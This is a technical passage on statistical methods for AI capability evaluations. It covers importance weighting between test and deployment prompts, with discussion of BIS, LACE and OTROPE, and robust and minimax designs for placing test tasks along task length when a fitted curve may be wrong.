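One approach fits a density model to each set of embeddings to estimate how common each kind of prompt is, then divides one density by the other. Small errors in the denominator can cause large errors in the ratio. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) therefore estimates the ratio directly.

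Another approach trains a classifier to tell deployment prompts from test prompts. If c(x) is the probability it gives that a prompt comes from deployment, and ρ is the share of deployment prompts in its training data, then

w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] · [c(x)/(1 − c(x))].

With equal numbers of test and deployment prompts, a perfect classifier that uses only length would give a long task a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78 of coming from deployment, and the formula would return the correct weight, 3.5. This approach doesn't require scores for the deployment prompts.

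Each additional feature that differs between test and deployment makes the weights more uneven. Suppose tasks have five independent yes-or-no features, each with the same shift as length in the invented example. The weights multiply, so the effective sample size falls to 0.39⁵ of n, or about 0.9%, which is about five tasks for a benchmark of 500. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and although these are not independent, a classifier can often use them to separate two collections of prompts almost perfectly. It then gives all the test prompts a near-zero probability of coming from deployment, and the weights depend on tiny differences between those probabilities.

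Afrin and Shihab used text-based weights to adjust AI graders' probabilities for a new domain, but their classifier, which used the words and word pairs in each question, typically separated the two domains perfectly. After they limited the largest weights and rescaled the rest, the weights were almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The adjusted probabilities had an average squared error of 0.362 with or without weighting.

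The code worked in a simulated shift with overlap, where the estimated weights reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the real domains did not overlap in the features they measured. But each classifier learned from only about 40 texts and then assigned weights to some of them, so overfitting may explain part of the perfect separation.

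### Clipping

A common response to extreme weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. This reduces variance but adds bias, because it gives too little weight to the inputs that are most underrepresented in the test relative to deployment.

If evaluators clip the weights in the invented example at 2, the self-normalised estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.61. The effective sample size rises from 195 to 268, and the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.9 points. With 500 tasks, clipping increases the mean squared error, because it adds 6 points of bias, which is more than either standard error. It would reduce the mean squared error only if the test had fewer than about 45 tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that clipping does not fix the causes of extreme weights, such as missing overlap or too many dimensions.

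Some analysts set the limit at a percentile of the weights, which can cancel the correction. In SWE-bench Verified, 9% of tasks take over an hour, and for a user who mostly has such tasks, only those tasks get large weights. Clipping at the 90th percentile would reduce them to the same value as the other tasks' weights and return the score to the original 76%.

### Predicting one code benchmark from another

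In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) test importance weighting on language models that write code. Their method, BIS, predicts a model's score on a new benchmark from the same model's scores on an old one, so only the prompts change. BIS needs the new prompts but not their solutions or tests, which take the most work to create.

BIS converts each prompt to an embedding with BERT, an older language model. It then fits one density model to the old prompts and another to the new ones. Each old score is weighted by the ratio of the two densities. BIS clips the weights at the 90th percentile and rescales them to sum to one.

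The experiments used four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks. Shi and colleagues combined eight of the benchmarks into a set of 992 problems and used it to predict scores on the ninth, BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems. They also predicted in the other direction, for a total of eight predictions. The average error was 1.1 points, and the largest was 1.9.

That result is for "code correctness", which the study measures with CodeBLEU, a score for how closely code resembles a reference solution. Code can resemble the solution and still fail to run. The study measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt only for the smallest model, where the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

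Shi and colleagues also prove that their estimate is unbiased, assuming that the old prompts cover every kind of new prompt and that the weights are ratios of the true densities. In practice, BIS estimates both densities from about a thousand prompts each and clips the result. They acknowledge that clipping can introduce bias, so the proof does not apply to the method that produced the 1.1-point error.

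The benchmark pair was also an easy test. Several of the methods that Shi and colleagues compared with BIS, including linear regression, had errors of the same size and opposite sign in the two directions. An unweighted average would produce this pattern, because its error is the difference between the two sets' averages, and swapping the sets only changes the sign. If that explains the pattern, ignoring the shift would have given an average error of about 1.7 points.

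BIS improved on this only with the right settings. The researchers set the clipping limit at the 90th percentile after seeing the errors on these same predictions, and the four other limits they tried gave average errors between 2.2 and 2.8 points. With samples of 100 prompts, individual errors reached 17 points.

The models are also old. CodeLlama dates from 2023, and the researchers chose it partly to avoid models that had seen the nine benchmarks in training, although one of them, HumanEval, from 2021, predates it. The results are weak evidence that BIS would work for current coding agents, or for a large difference between test and deployment.

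### Adding cheap automatic scores

Weighting uses only graded tasks, but predictions for ungraded tasks can add information. Suppose an automatic grader predicts that the invented model will pass 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, which averages to 62% in deployment. Graded test tasks show that the prediction for long tasks is 10 points too high. Long tasks make up 70% of deployment, so the correction is 7 points, which gives the right answer of 55%.

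Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust because it is correct in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends it to cases where only some test items are graded. Each graded item then needs a second weight, equal to 1 divided by its chance of being graded. This works only if graded and ungraded items with the same recorded features have the same success rate, which is doubtful when graders skip the hardest tasks.

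Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a related method called LACE. It applies when experts have graded a random part of a benchmark and cheap signals, such as an AI grader's scores, are available for all of it. As with BIS, the mix of prompts changes and the model stays the same. The deployment-weighted score is

estimate = Ȳ(graded) − β · [S̄(graded) − S̄(all)],

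where Ȳ is the average expert grade, S̄ is the average cheap score, and all the averages use importance weights. The coefficient β reflects how closely the cheap scores track the expert grades.

Suppose the graded tasks have a weighted expert average of 0.58 and a weighted AI average of 0.66, while the AI average over the whole benchmark is 0.62. The graded tasks were apparently a little easier than the rest. With β = 0.8, the estimate falls from 0.58 to 0.58 − 0.8 × (0.66 − 0.62) = 0.548. If the AI grader scores every task too high by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because the error cancels when one AI average is subtracted from the other.

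The cheap scores reduce variance by a fraction (1 − π)R², where π is the share of tasks with expert grades and R² is the share of variation in the weighted grades that the cheap scores explain. If experts grade 20% of the tasks and R² is 0.5, the variance falls by 40%. The cheap scores help with noisy grades, but they cannot correct for a kind of task missing from the benchmark.

The supporting theorem assumes that the weights are known exactly and have an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory needs assumptions of this kind. These assumptions are reasonable when the weights come from a few strata with known shares, but not when they are estimated from embeddings.

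Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's success varies with a feature such as difficulty or question length. They used eight benchmarks, three models (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B), and expert grades for 50 to 200 of 500 items. On average, LACE's mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with the expert grades alone, and LACE beat every other method in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of grades. This is good evidence that cheap scores can improve estimates made from a small set of expert grades. However, the experiments did not test the deployment-weighted score, so they do not show how well LACE corrects for a change in the mix of tasks.

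### When the model changes instead of the prompts

Evaluators can also use weighting to evaluate a newer model with grades of an older model's answers. The prompts stay the same, but the distribution of answers changes, so evaluators weight each graded answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

Weighting scores by the ratio of an answer's probabilities under two models works badly for long answers. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of terms, and small differences between models accumulate. Landesberg and Narayan tested these weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using five versions of a language model setup and reference grades from GPT-5. The effective sample size was less than 1% of the actual sample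 size.

A method for stabilising the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of setups correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. The old model had rarely written the kinds of answers typical of the new ones, and no adjustment to the weights could supply them.

Generating fresh answers worked much better, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan had each setup answer the prompts, scored the answers with an AI grader, and used a small set of reference grades to correct the grader's scores. Running a new model usually costs little compared with expert grading, so evaluators rarely need to rely on old answers alone.

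Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use old grades in a more limited way. Their method also has the new model answer the prompts and AI graders score the results. It uses human grades of the old model's answers only to estimate how far off the AI graders are:

estimate = average AI score of new answers + Σ wᵢ · (human grade − AI score) over old answers.

The weights come from optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. OTROPE places all the answers in an embedding space and chooses weights that bring the distribution of old answers as close as possible to that of the new ones. An old answer counts more if it resembles what the new model writes. The method doesn't need token probabilities, which many AI companies do not reveal.

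Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE by using it to estimate how often people prefer a model's answers to those of a set of rivals. The table gives OTROPE's average error in percentage points when the method combined weighted scores from several small AI graders.

| New model | Importance weights only | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
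| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

The first two rows use RewardBench 2, a collection of graded model answers, and the others use Chatbot Arena. OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, but an error of ten points is too large to tell similar models apart. Its results on RewardBench 2 also varied widely between repetitions.

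The estimate required both the AI scores and the human grades with transport weights. For the mix of Claude and human answers, the AI scores alone were off by about 25 points, and the weighted human grades alone were off by 24 to 27.

Optimal transport still requires overlap. Xiang and colleagues assume that the old answers cover the same regions of the embedding space as the new ones, and that the AI graders make similar errors on similar answers. A new model that solves problems in a way the old one never did would violate the first assumption. The target models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the experiments do not cover the large jumps in ability since those models.

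The error bound also depends on the number of embedding dimensions, d. One of its terms shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of new answers. With ten dimensions, halving that term takes 1,024 times as many answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore compress the embeddings first, which risks losing details that affect the grades.

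## Where should test points go if the fitted curve is wrong?

Evaluators who have not yet run their test can avoid most of the precision loss from reweighting by choosing the test points well. The best choice depends on how much they trust the curve they plan to fit.

Suppose evaluators plan to fit a straight line to success against task length. If the true relationship is straight, they should test only the shortest and longest tasks, since widely separated points fix the slope most precisely. If it is curved, a line fitted to those two ends will be wrong about the tasks in between. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, worked out how to balance precision against this kind of error. They assumed that the fitted formula is always somewhat wrong, whereas most earlier theory had treated it as correct.

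### A straight line fitted to a curved truth

The calculation is short in the version that Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, gives. Let x be the logarithm of task length, scaled so that the shortest tasks of interest are at −1 and the longest at 1. The true success function is slightly curved,

m(x) = a + bx + cx²,

but evaluators fit a straight line to n scores by least squares. The curvature c is the gap between success at the middle length and the average of success at the two ends. In the invented example, the success rates of 90%, 80% and 40% on short, medium and long tasks lie on the curve 0.8 − 0.25x − 0.15x², so the curvature is 15 percentage points in size.

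Assume that the test points lie symmetrically around 0 and that every score has the same noise variance, s². (For pass-or-fail scores the variance is m(1 − m), which is at most 0.25.) Then only one property of the design affects the accuracy of the line, its second moment:

τ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ².

This is the average squared distance of the test points from the middle. Its effect on the bias follows from the two fitted coefficients. The intercept is the average score, with expected value a + cτ, because x averages zero over the test points and x² averages τ. The slope has expected value b, since the term cx² shifts both ends equally. The line therefore predicts a + cτ + bx on average, and subtracting the truth gives

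bias at x = c(τ − x²).

The intercept has variance s²/n, the slope has variance s²/(nτ), and the two are uncorrelated, so

variance at x = (s²/n)(1 + x²/τ).

The integrated mean squared error (IMSE) adds up the variance and the squared bias over all lengths from −1 to 1. The integral of x² over that range is 2/3 and the integral of x⁴ is 2/5, which gives

IMSE = (2s²/n)(1 + 1/(3τ)) + 2c²[(τ − 1/3)² + 4/45].

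Testing only at the two ends makes τ equal to 1, and testing evenly across the range makes it 1/3.

| | Half the tasks at each end | Tasks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment τ | 1 | 1/3 |
| Integrated variance | (2s²/n)(1 + 1/3) = 8s²/(3n) | (2s²/n)(1 + 1) = 4s²/n |
| Integrated squared bias | 2c²(4/9 + 4/45) ≈ 1.07c² | 2c²(0 + 4/45) ≈ 0.18c² |

Compared with testing at the ends, even spacing adds 4s²/(3n) of variance and removes 8c²/9 of squared bias, so it gives the more accurate line when c² exceeds 1.5s²/n. With s² = 0.25 and n = 100, the threshold for c² is 0.00375, which is a curvature of about 6 percentage points. The invented model has a curvature of 15 points, so even spacing gives the better line for it in any test of more than about 17 tasks. With 100 tasks, the root mean squared error of the predictions is 8.4 points with even spacing and 12.4 with testing at the ends.

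If the line turns out to be right, it takes 150 evenly spaced tasks to match the precision of 100 at the ends. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) measures this loss of precision in a similar way, by comparing robust designs with the most precise one when the working model is correct.

The last 0.18c² of squared bias comes from fitting a straight line, so it remains wherever the points are placed, and only a more flexible working model can reduce it.

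### How far to spread the points

A design need not be at either extreme. Setting the derivative of the IMSE with respect to τ to zero gives the best second moment:

τ²(τ − 1/3) = s²/(6nc²).

As the test grows or the curvature increases, the right-hand side shrinks and the best τ falls towards 1/3. Box and Draper expressed the answer as √τ, the root-mean-square distance of the points from the middle.

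| Source of error | Best √τ |
|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.58 |
| Variance and bias equal | 0.62 |
| Variance four times the bias | 0.72 |
| Variance only | As large as possible |

The paper became famous for the conclusion Box and Draper drew from this table, that the best design for a typical experiment is almost the one an experimenter would choose by ignoring noise and minimizing only bias. They took equal variance and bias as typical because they reasoned that people choose a formula and a range for which the misfit is about as large as the noise, though they admitted that this idea was imprecise.

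For capability evaluations, the conclusion depends on the size of the test. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks and s² = 0.25, variance and bias are equal only at a large curvature, about 22 points. With 1,000 tasks, they are equal at 7 points. With 100 tasks and a curvature of 6 points, even spacing and placing all tasks at the two ends have the same IMSE, and the best √τ, 0.79, gives an IMSE 16% lower. Evaluators with a small test and a nearly straight relationship should therefore put extra tasks near the ends but keep some in between. For the invented model, which has stronger curvature, spacing 100 tasks evenly comes within about 5% of the lowest possible IMSE.

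If the truth is quadratic, only the second moment matters. Testing half the tasks at −0.58 and half at 0.58 also gives τ = 1/3, so it has the same IMSE as even spacing. The two designs differ if the truth is cubic, because the bias is then smallest when the average of x⁴ is 1/5. Evenly spread points have this average, but for the two-point design it is 1/9. Box and Draper proved that when the truth is a polynomial of degree d, a straight-line fit has the least bias if the design's moments up to order d + 1 equal those of an even spread. Evenly spread points satisfy this for every d. Still, Box and Draper did not think that bias alone always required even spacing, since most real relationships are smooth and their higher-order terms are small.

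### Matching the design to deployment

The IMSE above weights all values of x between −1 and 1 equally, but what counts as equal depends on the scale. If tasks range from one minute to 16 hours, half of them take less than 31 minutes when they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, while half take more than eight hours when they are spread evenly in minutes. The deployment distribution Q resolves the ambiguity because it weights each task length by its importance to the user, whichever scale is used.

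Define the target as the line that fits best in deployment, meaning the values of θ₀ and θ₁ that minimize

Σ Q(x) [m(x) − θ₀ − θ₁x]².

Write ψ(x) = m(x) − θ₀ − θ₁x for the misfit that remains. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to θ₀ and θ₁ are zero, which means that

Σ Q(x) ψ(x) = 0 and Σ Q(x) x ψ(x) = 0.

By the left-hand equation, the misfit averages to zero over the deployment distribution Q. The target line's average over Q is therefore exactly the deployment score, even if the line is wrong at every length.

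Now suppose that evaluators test inputs of kind x with frequency k(x) and give each score a weight w(x) in the fit. The expected coefficients solve the same two equations with k(x)w(x) in place of Q(x). If

k(x) w(x) is proportional to Q(x),

the equations are identical, and the fitted coefficients have no bias relative to the target, whatever the shape of m. For a target that gives all inputs equal importance, Wiens, in *Bias Constrained Minimax Robust Designs for Misspecified Regression Models*, proves that no other combination of design and weights achieves this for every possible misfit.

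With equal weights, the rule is simply to test in the same proportions as deployment. Take the invented model with a deployment mix of 20% short, 20% medium and 60% long tasks, for which the true deployment score is 58%. Noise aside, three test mixes give these results:

| Test mix (short, medium, long) | Line's predictions for each length | Predicted deployment score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 90%, 65%, 40% | 55% |
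| 33%, 33%, 33% | 95%, 70%, 45% | 60% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 96%, 69%, 42% | 58% |

Only the test that matches deployment gives the right score. The even test would have given the right score for a user with equal numbers of each kind, whose true score is 70%.

The errors in the other two rows are small because both tests include plenty of long tasks. In the earlier example with only 10% long tasks, the unweighted line was off by seven points. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes how a shift in distribution can amplify such errors, even when the working model includes a curve close to the truth in both settings. Evaluators who inherit such a test can only adjust the weights, trading bias against variance as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes. A matched design avoids this tradeoff because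 it needs no large weights.

Logistic curves, such as the one METR fits to task length, behave similarly. If evaluators fit the curve by ordinary maximum likelihood and match the weighted design to Q, the curve's average prediction over Q equals the weighted average of the scores. But the curve can still be wrong at particular lengths even when its average is correct, so a 50% time horizon read off it can be wrong too.

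Uniform designs are prominent in this literature only because papers usually give all inputs equal importance. Box and Draper mentioned in 1959 that C. L. Mallows had already extended their result to unequal importance, in unpublished work. *Optimal designs for testing the functional form of a regression* (Biedermann and Dette, 2001) reaches the same condition by looking for the design with the best guaranteed chance of detecting a wrong formula. That design tests each input with a frequency proportional to v(x)/w(x), where v is the importance of the input and w its weight in the fit, so the product of frequency and weight is again proportional to the importance. A uniform design is best only if v(x)/w(x) is constant, and Biedermann and Dette warn that it is otherwise not necessarily a good choice.

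### Unbiased designs with the least variance

Many combinations of frequencies and weights have the product Q(x), and some give more precise curves than others. A paper by Wiens from 2000, which his 2015 survey summarizes, finds the combination with the smallest integrated variance when all inputs matter equally and the noise is constant. For a straight line between −1 and 1, it is

k(x) ∝ √(1 + 3x²) and w(x) ∝ 1/√(1 + 3x²),

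where ∝ means "is proportional to". Evaluators test the ends twice as densely as the middle and count each score there half as much. Points near the ends have the most influence on the slope, so extra tests there reduce the variance most, and the lower weights keep those tests from biasing the line.

The integrated variance falls by only about 5%, from 4s²/n to 3.81s²/n, and the squared bias stays at 0.18c². As the degree of the polynomial increases, the reduction in variance approaches about 9%.

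Noise in pass-or-fail scores varies and is largest where the model succeeds half the time. *Minimum Variance Unbiased Weights and Designs for Biased Regression Models* (Wiens, 1998) covers noise that varies in an unknown way. In that case, the square root in the formula for k becomes a power of 2/3, so evaluators test the ends about 2.5 times as densely as the middle.

The same algebra works for any deployment distribution. If task length has mean μ and variance v under Q, the best weights for a line are

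w(x) ∝ 1/√(1 + (x − μ)²/v), with k(x) ∝ Q(x)/w(x).

In the example with 20% short, 20% medium and 60% long tasks, μ = 0.4 and v = 0.64. Of 100 test tasks, the formula assigns 29 to short, 16 to medium and 55 to long, with weights of 0.69, 1.25 and 1.09. Compared with a proportional sample, this lowers the average variance of the predictions across deployment tasks by about 5% but raises the variance of the overall deployment score by about 4%. An unweighted sample proportional to deployment is therefore better for evaluators who want only that score.

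### Testing whether the curve fits

A line fitted to scores at two lengths passes exactly through both averages, even if the true relationship is curved, so this design provides no evidence about whether a line fits. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal Designs Which Are Efficient for Lack of Fit Tests*, consider this an even more serious problem than the contrast between classical designs and the spread-out ones that practitioners prefer.

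With three or more lengths, evaluators can run a lack-of-fit test, which compares how far the average score at each length falls from the line with how much scores vary within each length. Suppose the invented model attempts 100 tasks at each of the three lengths and passes 90, 80 and 40. The best-fitting line predicts 95%, 70% and 45%, so it misses by 5, 10 and 5 percentage points.

1. **Measure the misfit.** Multiply the squared misses by the group size and add them up: 100 × (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 1.5. With three groups and two fitted coefficients, one degree of freedom is left, so the division by 3 − 2 changes nothing.
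2. **Measure the noise.** The average variance of scores within a group is about 0.165.
3. **Compare them.** The ratio is 9.1. If the truth were straight, noise would produce a ratio above 3.9 only about 5% of the time, so the evaluators reject the line.

For a quadratic truth and a symmetric design, the strength of the evidence depends on nc²(κ − τ²)/s², where κ is the average of x⁴ over the test points. This is why Box and Draper advised against a small κ after choosing τ to keep the IMSE low. For any symmetric two-point design, κ − τ² is zero, including the design at ±0.58 that matched even spacing on IMSE.

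| Design | Integrated variance (× s²/n) | Integrated squared bias (× c²) | κ − τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 2.67 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Half at each of −0.58 and 0.58 | 4.00 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Evenly spread | 4.00 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| A third at each of −1, 0 and 1 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Half at the ends, half evenly spread | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Passing a lack-of-fit test is weak evidence that the line is right. With s² = 0.25 and a curvature of 15 points, three equal groups need about 390 tasks in total for an 80% chance of detecting the curve. Evenly spread tasks, with a test for a quadratic term, need about 980. But the same curvature makes even spacing the better design with as few as 17 tasks. Wiens's chapter on bias-constrained designs reports a similar pattern in simulations, where misfits too small for the usual tests to detect still ruined the performance of classical designs.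 Evaluators should therefore allow for curvature when they plan the test, even without proof of it.

The three-length design looks good in the table because the table assumes the true curve is quadratic. It would miss a dip in success between the lengths it covers. Wiens (1991), in *Designs for approximately linear regression*, proved that a uniform design gives the best worst-case power to detect a broad class of misfits, assuming all inputs are equally important. In METR's task data, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which a test without tasks in that range could not have revealed.

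In practice, evaluators choose from a finite list of task types or lengths. Wiens (2019), in *Maximin power designs in testing lack of fit*, shows that the best design for detecting misfit then includes every item on the list. A design that leaves any out will detect some misfits no more often than it raises false alarms, although Wiens grants that these misfits may be unrealistic. Testing each point equally often becomes close to ideal as the list grows, but may not be with a short list. In one example with a cubic curve and seven possible points, the best design puts under 1% of the tests at a point far from the others and 13–19% at each of the rest. A cubic can bend to pass close to an isolated point, so scores there are little help in checking whether its shape is right.

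When evaluators fit a logistic or similar curve to pass-or-fail outcomes, the precision of a design depends on the unknown success rates, so they need a rough guess of those rates before they begin, perhaps from an earlier model's results. Wiens (2010), in *Robustness of design for the testing of lack of fit*, constructs designs for testing and estimating such curves.

Bischoff and Miller propose a practical way to check the curve's fit while keeping the estimate precise. Evaluators choose a share r of the tasks to spread according to the importance of each input, and place the rest where they make the estimate most precise. For a straight line with all lengths equally important, half of the rest go to each end. The design is r times as efficient at detecting misfit as the best possible design for that purpose. With r = 0.5, the variance of the slope is 1.5 times what it would be with all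 tasks at the ends, compared with 3 times for a fully even spread.

If the test rejects the line, Bischoff and Miller regard the data as useless for estimating the line's coefficients. Evaluators can still use the data to group the tasks by length and report the average score in each group, weighted by its share of deployment. They can also fit a more flexible curve to the intermediate lengths, which they would not have covered if they had tested only at the two ends.

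## How can a design guard against the worst misfit?

Box and Draper's method starts from a guess about the true curve, such as that it is quadratic. Evaluators without such a guess can use a minimax design, which minimizes the worst-case error over a stated set of possible curves. Peter Huber derived such designs for straight-line fits in 1975, and Wiens extended them to other working models in 1992.

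### The set of possible curves

Suppose evaluators care equally about N task lengths. (If some lengths are more common in deployment, they can choose the list so that each entry stands for an equal share of deployment tasks.) The true success function is

m(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + ψ(x),

where θ₀ + θ₁x is again the best-fitting line and ψ(x) is the departure from it. The departure can have any shape that meets two conditions.

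It must be orthogonal to the model's terms, as the misfit from any best-fitting line is:

Σ ψ(x) = 0 and Σ x ψ(x) = 0.

Without this condition, raising the line by 5 points and lowering the departure by 5 points at every length would leave m(x) unchanged, so there would be no single correct line against which to measure bias.

The departure's total squared size must also have a limit, because otherwise the worst-case error of every design would be infinite:

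Σ ψ(x)² ≤ Nδ².

Here δ is the largest root-mean-square misfit that the evaluators want to guard against. Over 40 equally spaced lengths, the root-mean-square misfit between the invented model's curve and its best line is about 4.7 percentage points.

### The worst-case loss

Let k(x) be the share of the n tests at length x, placed symmetrically around the middle, and let τ again be the average of x² over the tests. Adding up the variance of the line's predictions over all N lengths gives (s²/n)V, where

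V = N + Σx²/τ.

The departure adds bias by shifting the fitted line. The line's intercept is too high by

e = Σ k(x) ψ(x),

which is the average departure over the tests. Since ψ sums to zero, subtracting 1/N from every k(x) leaves e unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its size:

e² = [Σ (k(x) − 1/N) ψ(x)]² ≤ [Σ k(x)² − 1/N] · Nδ².

The shift contributes Ne² to the total squared bias, and the departure itself contributes up to Nδ². Together they come to at most Nδ²B, where

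B = N Σ k(x)².

A departure can also tilt the line, but for the designs compared below the worst tilt does less harm than the worst shift.

The quantity 1/Σk(x)² is like the effective sample size, except that it counts lengths instead of tasks. It equals two for a test split equally between two lengths, however many tasks the test contains. B is N divided by this quantity.

The worst-case total squared error is (s²/n)V + Nδ²B. Dividing it by s²/n + Nδ², which is the same for every design, gives the loss that Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, minimizes:

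(1 − ν)V + νB, where ν = Nδ²/(s²/n + Nδ²).

The number ν is the weight placed on bias rather than noise. At ν = 0, evaluators assume the line is exactly right and minimize V by putting half the tests at each end, which makes τ as large as possible. At ν = 1, they ignore noise and minimize Σk(x)², which is smallest when all the shares are equal. For ν between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to x² − α wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. The cutoff α falls as ν rises, so the tests spread inward from the ends.

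The worst curve for a design has ψ(x) proportional to k(x) − 1/N, so that the model does unusually well at exactly the lengths in the test. With 40 lengths, a test at only the two ends, and a δ of 2 points, the worst curve lies 8.7 points above its best line at the two ends and half a point below it at the other 38 lengths, so the fitted line is 8.7 points too high everywhere. Such a curve would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a developer who knew which lengths the test used could produce something like it by training on them.

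### Forty task lengths

Wiens works through an example with 40 equally spaced values of x between −1 and 1. These could represent task lengths from one minute to 16 hours on a logarithmic scale, each 19% longer than the one before. The table shows the best design for several values of ν. Wiens gives the results for 0, 0.28 and 1, and the other rows follow from the same formulas. The second column gives the misfit corresponding to each ν, assuming 100 pass-or-fail tests with s² = 0.25.

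| ν | Misfit guarded against (δ) | Where the tests go | Variance term V | Maximum-bias term B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Half at each end | 54 | 20 |
| 0.28 | 0.5 points | Almost all at the four lengths nearest each end | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 points | The seven lengths nearest each end | 57 | 3.9 |
| 0.86 | 2.0 points | Every length, in proportion to x² | 62 | 1.8 |
| 0.972 | 4.7 points | Every length, with 2.5 times as many at the ends as in the middle | 71 | 1.1 |
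| 1 | Unlimited | Evenly | 80 | 1 |

Compared with testing only at the two ends, the compromise at ν = 0.28 raises the variance term by only 3% and cuts the maximum-bias term by 70%. Of 100 tests, it puts about 20 at each end and about 15, 10 and 5 at the next three lengths inward from each end.

But that design includes almost no tasks between 1.7 minutes and 9 hours long. It is the best design only if the true curve is within about half a point of a straight line. The design for ν = 0.5 still has a gap from about 3 minutes to 5.5 hours. With 100 tests, the best design covers every length only if evaluators want to guard against a misfit of about 2 points or more. For the invented model's misfit of 4.7 points, the best design spreads the tests nearly evenly.

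### Choosing ν

A common objection to minimax designs is that ν is a matter of judgment. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, leave the choice to the user and say it is typically 0.5. This default can mislead evaluators, because the misfit it represents depends on the number of tasks in the test and the number of lengths on the list. With 40 lengths, ν = 0.5 guards against a misfit of 2.5 points in a test of 10 tasks, but only 0.8 points in a test of 100.

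Evaluators would do better to choose δ, perhaps from earlier models' results, and calculate ν from it. Adding tests does not shrink a real misfit, although Wiens's formulation shrinks the limit on the misfit as n grows to keep bias and noise comparable in the large-sample theory. With δ fixed at 2 points, ν rises from 0.86 with 100 tests to 0.985 with 1,000, and the best design moves closer to an even spread.

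Guessing δ too high raises the worst-case loss less than guessing it too low. If evaluators plan for a misfit of 4.7 points when 2 would have been enough, their worst-case loss is 6% above the lowest possible, compared with 14% if they plan for 2 points when they should have planned for 4.7. If they use the ν = 0.28 design when they should have planned for 4.7, the loss is about two and a half times the lowest possible.

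Evaluators can also set a limit on the maximum bias and minimize the variance within it, instead of choosing ν directly. Wiens proves that this leads to the same family of designs. Suppose a design minimizes (1 − ν)V + νB, and its maximum-bias term B is 6. No other design with a B of 6 or less can have a smaller V, because its total would then be below the minimum. The same argument works if evaluators limit the variance and minimize the bias.

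A limit on bias is easier to express in percentage points than a value of ν. By the inequality above, the misfit can shift the predicted average score over the list by at most δ√(B − 1). If evaluators want to guard against a misfit of 2 points and can tolerate an error of 3 points in the average, B can be at most 1 + (3/2)² = 3.25. The most precise design within this limit has ν of about 0.61 and a variance term of about 58, 7% above the minimum.

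Wiens chose 0.28 by setting √(B/V), which he calls the coefficient of maximum bias, to about one third. Neither B nor V includes the size of the misfit or the noise, so this ratio is a less useful guide than a limit in percentage points.

### From shares to whole tests

When the working model is a straight line, the formula x² − α gives the best shares almost directly. For other working models, Wiens uses a step-by-step search. It starts from a small design, calculates how much one more test at each length would reduce the loss, adds the test that would reduce it most, and repeats until the shares settle.

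The shares must then be rounded to whole numbers of tests. Wiens rounds every number up, then removes the surplus tests one at a time, each time taking the one that matters least. With a budget of ten tests, the rounded ν = 0.28 design has three tests at each end and two at each neighboring length. Wiens reports that rounding raises the loss only from 41.66 to 42.22. But the maximum-bias term rises from 6.1 to 10.4, so evaluators who have set a limit on bias should check that the rounded design still meets it.

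A more common rounding method guarantees that increasing the total number of tests never reduces the number at any length. In Wiens's example of a quadratic curve and 14 tests, the common method gave a loss of 2,521, compared with 38.66 for his method. Capability evaluations usually have hundreds of tasks, which makes rounding less of a problem.

The most precise design for a cubic curve puts about 15% of the tests at each end and 35% at each of −0.45 and 0.45. Robust designs keep these four groups but spread each over neighboring task lengths. Wiens's survey recommends this spreading as a simple, nearly optimal way to make any classical design more robust. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator would replace many 15-minute tasks with tasks of 11, 13, 15, 18 and 21 minutes. The clusters can still leave gaps, as in the ν = 0.28 design, so this method suits only small misfits.

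### Spikes at the tested lengths

On a continuous range of lengths, the set of possible curves is so broad that every fixed test has an infinite worst-case loss. The formula for B shows why. A test at the two ends has B = N/2, which is 20 for a list of 40 lengths and 500 for a list of 1,000. Even 100 tests at 100 different lengths have B = 10 on the longer list. As the list becomes finer, a curve can have narrower spikes at the tested lengths, which add little to the total squared misfit but shift the fitted line a long way.

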